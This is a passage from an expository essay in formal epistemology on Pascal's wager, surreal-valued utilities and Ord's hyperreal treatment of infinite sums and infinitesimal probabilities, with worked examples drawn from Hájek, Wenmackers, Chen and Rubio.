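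This uniqueness is compatible with Pruss's result that bets with real payoffs cannot distinguish a credence of ε from one of 3ε, because Hammond's agent also ranks lotteries whose objective probabilities are infinitesimal. If she values a prize she wins if her opponent makes a mistake exactly as much as the same prize in a lottery with chance 3ε, her credence in the mistake is 3ε. This measures one infinitesimal by another, so it works only if she already understands what a chance of ε is. The theorem also assumes finitely many possibilities, which suits most games but does not cover the dart or the endless coin tosses.

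### Pascal's wager

In the seventeenth century, Blaise Pascal argued that it is rational to "wager for God", roughly by committing oneself to a religious life. If God exists, the reward for wagering is infinite, and all the other outcomes have finite value. Any positive credence in God's existence, multiplied by ∞, gives ∞, so wagering has a higher expected utility than not wagering.

Hájek (2003), in *Waging War on Pascal's Wager*, objects that ∞ is too coarse for this argument. Suppose someone tosses a coin to decide whether to wager. Half of ∞ is still ∞, so tossing the coin has the same expected utility as wagering. Regularity extends the problem to everything an agent might do. If she goes for a beer instead, she must still give positive credence to ending up wagering for God, so going for a beer also has infinite expected utility.

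We can avoid this by giving the reward an infinite value α from a system in which α/2 is smaller than α. Tossing the coin is then only about half as good as wagering. But such a system also contains infinitesimals, and Hájek reports that Oppy (1990), in *On Rescher On Pascal's Wager*, suggested that a person's credence in God might be infinitesimal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pascal's Wager* mention a possible reason, that there are infinitely many possible gods. Someone with no reason to favour any of them might spread her credence evenly, as in a fair lottery.

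Suppose that the reward is worth α and that a religious life costs the agent 5 units of utility whether or not God exists.

| Credence in God | Expected reward | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| one in a million | α/1,000,000 | wager |
| 1/√α | √α | wager |
| 10/α | 10 | wager |
| 1/α | 1 | do not wager |
| 1/α² | 1/α | do not wager |

The last four credences are all infinitesimal, so the agent has to know how her credence compares with 5/α, not just that it is infinitesimal. Nothing about her seems to determine the comparison.

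Tripling her infinitesimals never changes a preference between bets with real payoffs, but it can change her decision here. With a credence of 2/α, the expected reward is 2 and she should not wager. With 6/α, it is 6 and she should. Pruss's theorem does not cover this case because the infinite reward turns an infinitesimal difference in credence into a real difference in value.

Infinite prizes could therefore measure credences that real-valued prizes cannot. In Hájek's account, an agent gives a proposition the credence 1/α exactly when she thinks 1 unit is the fair price for a bet that pays α if it is true. An observer could use this to infer her credences from her choices, but it does not help her decide whether to wager, because she would already need to know how much the chance of the reward is worth to her.

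Wenmackers (2018), in *Do Infinitesimal Probabilities Neutralize the Infinite Utility in Pascal's Wager?*, concludes that a small enough infinitesimal cancels the infinite reward. She compares this with finite-reward versions of the wager, whose success also depends on the exact combination of credence and reward. The comparison is correct, but a real credence can be roughly right, and evidence can change it. *Infinity in Pascal's Wager* argues that no assignment of values is privileged. It also considers keeping ∞ and adding a single infinitesimal, but then their product is undefined.

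Pascal seems to have anticipated the problem. He restricted his argument to cases where there are not infinitely many chances of losing against one of winning, which both Hájek and Wenmackers take to exclude infinitesimals. Hájek points out that Pascal must then show that reason forbids an infinitesimal credence in God as well as a credence of 0, but regularity forbids only a credence of 0.

Hájek also describes a version in which any positive credence in God is enough to justify the wager. Each outcome has an earthly value and a heavenly value, and any gain in heavenly value, however small, outweighs any gain in earthly value. An agent with an infinitesimal credence in God should therefore wager, because her expected heavenly value is positive, while an agent with credence 0 has no such reason. Regularity would then commit everyone who thinks God's existence possible to the wager. This version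 depends on the strong assumption that no earthly good can outweigh even an infinitesimal chance of heaven.

### Surreal utilities

Standard decision theory excludes infinite rewards by an axiom of continuity. The axiom requires that if you prefer C to B and B to A, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. Hájek and Jackson explain in *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations* how Pascal's reward violates it. Any positive real probability of salvation is better than 1 dollar, and a zero probability is worse, so no gamble between salvation and nothing is exactly as good as 1 dollar.

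Chen and Rubio keep the axiom but let the chances be surreal numbers. Each surreal number is defined by two sets of earlier ones and lies between them. The infinite number ω is the first number above 0, 1, 2, 3, …, and 1/ω is the first number above 0 and below 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, …. If salvation is worth ω and a dollar is worth 1, a chance of 1/ω at salvation is exactly as good as a dollar.

In "Surreal Decisions", Chen and Rubio prove that, for a finite space of lotteries, an agent's preferences satisfy four axioms exactly when some surreal-valued utility function represents them. The axioms are completeness, transitivity, and versions of continuity and independence that allow surreal chances. The theory also preserves preferences that are lost when infinite utility is written as ∞. A fair coin toss that pays ω for heads and 10,000 for tails is worth ω/2 + 5,000, while one that pays ω or nothing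 is worth only ω/2. If ∞ replaced ω, both tosses would be worth ∞.

Chen and Rubio also apply the theory to a choice between several gods. In one example, Zeus gives his followers a reward of ω₁₀₀ and Apollo gives atheists a reward of ω₁₃₇, where a higher subscript means an infinitely larger number. If the agent has credence 0.5 in Zeus and 0.1 in Apollo, atheism is her best choice, because Apollo's reward exceeds any finite multiple of Zeus's. If her credence in Apollo is 1/ω₁₃₇, she should follow Zeus. They conclude that the wager does not let the agent ignore the evidence, since the right choice depends on her credences, which should follow the evidence.

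This is less reassuring when the credences are infinitesimal. If the agent's credence in Apollo were 1/√ω₁₃₇, atheism would be best again, because √ω₁₃₇ is infinitely larger than ω₁₀₀. Ordinary evidence multiplies the odds of a hypothesis by a real factor, so it can never take an agent from one of these credences to the other, or from a real credence to an infinitesimal one. Chen and Rubio describe a man, Blaise, who at first would not sell his ticket to salvation at any price, but becomes willing to sell it for money after getting enough evidence against it. They infer that his credence has become infinitesimal. But that requires evidence that is infinitely less likely if the ticket is genuine than if it is not.

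With surreal utilities, a small bribe can also reverse a preference between infinite rewards. Theresa has credence 0.6 in Odin and 0.4 in Ra, and each offers a reward of ω. Following Odin is better by 0.2ω, so no finite sum of money could persuade her to switch. But if her credences in the two gods differed by only 1/ω, Odin's advantage would be 1 unit, and the followers of Ra could win her over with a bribe worth more than that. Chen and Rubio accept that their theory can't represent someone who would still refuse.

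### Infinite totals

In *Evaluating the Infinite*, Ord (2025) uses the hyperreals to give infinite totals exact values. He treats the sequence of a series' partial sums as a hyperreal number, which is the series' total. The partial sums of 1 + 1 + 1 + … are 1, 2, 3, …, so the total is α (Ord writes ω). The total of 2 + 2 + 2 + … is 2α, and that of 0 + 1 + 1 + … is α − 1.

This gives the St Petersburg gamble, which pays 2ⁿ with probability 1/2ⁿ for every n, an infinite expected value of about log₂ α. That is smaller than α/k for every natural number k, so Ord ranks the gamble below any positive real chance of a reward worth α. An infinitesimal chance of that reward may rank below the gamble, since a chance of 1/α is worth only 1.

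Some totals depend on the ultrafilter. The partial sums of 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + … are 1, −1, 2, −2, 3, −3, …. If the ultrafilter contains the odd numbers, the total is α/2 + 1/2, and otherwise it is −α/2. Ord considers leaving such totals undefined, or choosing one ultrafilter and accepting the arbitrariness. He prefers a third option, calling a claim determinately true if it holds for every free ultrafilter, and indeterminate if it holds for some but not others. It is then determinately true that the total is infinite and that adding 7 to one term raises the total by 7, but indeterminate whether the total is positive.

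An agent could treat her credences in the hyperreal lottery in the same way. It would be determinate that a perfect square is more likely to win than ticket 9, but her credence in the set built from factorials would have no determinate value, not even an approximate one. However, this policy gives up much of what the hyperreals seemed to offer for decisions. Ord ranks one endless stream of benefits above another exactly when its running total eventually moves ahead and stays ahead, which we can check without hyperreals. He defends using hyperreals because they also express differences and ratios between values, which we need when the options are uncertain.

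Ord also sketches a theory of infinitesimal probability in which the probability that something never happens is the probability that it has not happened by time α. If a fair coin is tossed once a second from second 1, the probability that it lands heads forever is 1/2^α. If the tossing starts at second 2, the probability is twice as large. So the second of Williamson's coins is twice as likely as the first to land heads forever. Bottazzi and Katz get the same ratio when they stop both coins at the same second.

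The theory needs a starting point and a unit for time, and Ord suggests the Big Bang and the Planck time. He admits that he has no principled reason for choosing α, since α/2 also comes after every finite time. If α is even, choosing α/2 would make the probability of heads forever 1/2^(α/2), which is infinitely larger than 1/2^α. This would not affect any bet on heads forever with a real-valued prize. But a bet with a prize worth 2^α would be worth 1 if we chose α and 2^(α/2) if we chose α/2.

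If an agent uses infinite sums to derive her credences by counting worlds, the real part of a credence can depend on the order in which she lists the worlds. Suppose that infinitely many worlds contain someone in exactly her situation, and she wants to know how likely she is to see a coin land heads. She could divide the number of worlds where that person sees heads by the number of all the worlds. This is the fair lottery again, with worlds as tickets, but the worlds are not already numbered. If she lists heads worlds and tails worlds alternately, the answer is 1/2 or infinitely close to it. If she lists two heads worlds for every tails world, she can still include every world, and the answer is about 2/3. Counting also ignores any bias in the coin. If each toss produces one heads world and one tails world, they count equally even when the coin favours heads, unless she gives them unequal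 weights.
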